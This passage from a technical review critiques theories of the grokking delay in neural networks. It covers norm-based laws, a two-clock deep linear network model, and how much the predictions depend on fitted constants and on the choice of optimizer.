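The paper also claims that no delay is possible unless the norm falls. The experiments on networks held at a fixed norm, by an overlapping group of authors, are evidence against this. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) limits the claim to a "contraction regime" in which weight decay steadily shrinks the weights. This excludes sparse parity, where the norm grows. The original paper counted the 15 sparse-parity runs without a delay as confirmation, but they do not test the narrower theorem.

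### Two clocks in a deep linear network

*Deciphering Two Training Clocks in Grokking via Deep Linear Network Theory* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) explains the delay differently, by comparing how two errors shrink in networks without nonlinear steps, trained with cross-entropy and weight decay. One clock measures the time to fit the training data, and the other measures the time until the network's overall input–output matrix becomes simple.

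The estimate of the first timescale, the time to reach a training loss $\varepsilon$, assumes that the gap between the correct answer's logit and each wrong answer's logit grows at a constant rate. Cross-entropy falls exponentially with this gap, so the time grows only as $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$.

The second clock depends on the matrix's singular values $s_i$, which measure how strongly it acts along different directions. In a network with $L$ layers, weight decay amounts to a penalty on $\sum_i s_i^{2/L}$. With three or more layers, this pushes hardest on the smallest singular values and so favours matrices of low rank. Let $\Delta$ be the remaining gap between the regularized loss and its final value. Tan and colleagues assume that late in training

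$$\frac{d\Delta}{dt} \approx -\Delta^{2\theta}, \qquad \tfrac12 < \theta < 1,$$

up to constant factors. The gap then closes as a power of time, and reaching a precision $\delta$ takes a time proportional to $\delta^{-(2\theta-1)}$. For $\theta = 3/4$, a hundredfold improvement in precision takes ten times as long, whereas on the first clock it adds only a fixed amount of time.

Both results follow from their assumptions, but the assumptions already contain most of the conclusion. In Beck and colleagues' logistic regression, the training loss falls as $1/t$, which already makes fitting polynomial in time. The two assumptions also cannot both hold forever, because the second requires the matrix to approach a finite limit, and the correct answer's lead must then stop growing. Both can hold long enough to reach a given training loss, but not long enough to compare the two timescales at ever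 higher precision.

Grokking does not require polynomial decay either. In ridge regression, training and test error both decay exponentially, and a large difference between their rates is enough to produce grokking. The excess test loss in Kim's modular-addition network also decayed exponentially. Tan and colleagues trained a nonlinear network on addition modulo 113 and found that the effective rank of its learned map fell late in training, along with the test loss. They offer this as an illustration and do not measure $\theta$, so the theory does not give a number of training steps for any network.

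### Prediction or calibration

Only the linear models predict a delay entirely from quantities known before training. For neural networks, at least one constant in the prediction comes from the result of training. Kim's formula gives the rate in advance but not the logarithm, and Pracher and colleagues fitted the position of their boundary to the same grid it describes. The exponential law for a fixed norm uses a critical norm taken from a run that has already generalized and an exponent that doubled from one architecture to the next.

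*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* tries to forecast the delay during training by estimating how fast the norm shrinks and its final value from the first 100 steps after the network has fitted its data. Over 60 runs, the forecast was off by 34.6% on average and was too long in 57 of them. The delays varied by only about 19% between runs, so always guessing the average delay would have been off by around 15%.

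Each formula assumes a particular optimizer. Most of the derivations cover plain gradient descent, Kim adds momentum, and none gives the delay under AdamW, which many of the transformer experiments use. With the same settings, $\eta = 0.001$ and $\lambda = 1$, all five transformers trained with AdamW generalized, while none of those trained with plain stochastic gradient descent even fitted the training data. Values of $\lambda$ are therefore not comparable across optimizers. Kim's main run used a $\lambda$ more than 3,000 times smaller than the AdamW runs did, yet weight decay alone would shrink its unconstrained weights at a similar rate, 0.06% per step compared with 0.1% in the AdamW runs.

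Even among AdamW experiments, the time to generalize scales differently with learning rate. In the transformers of *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, it varied roughly as $\eta^{-1.6}\lambda^{-0.8}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. In the small networks of *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, a tenfold change in learning rate at $\lambda = 3$ changed the time sevenfold, which gives an exponent of about −0.85 for $\eta$.
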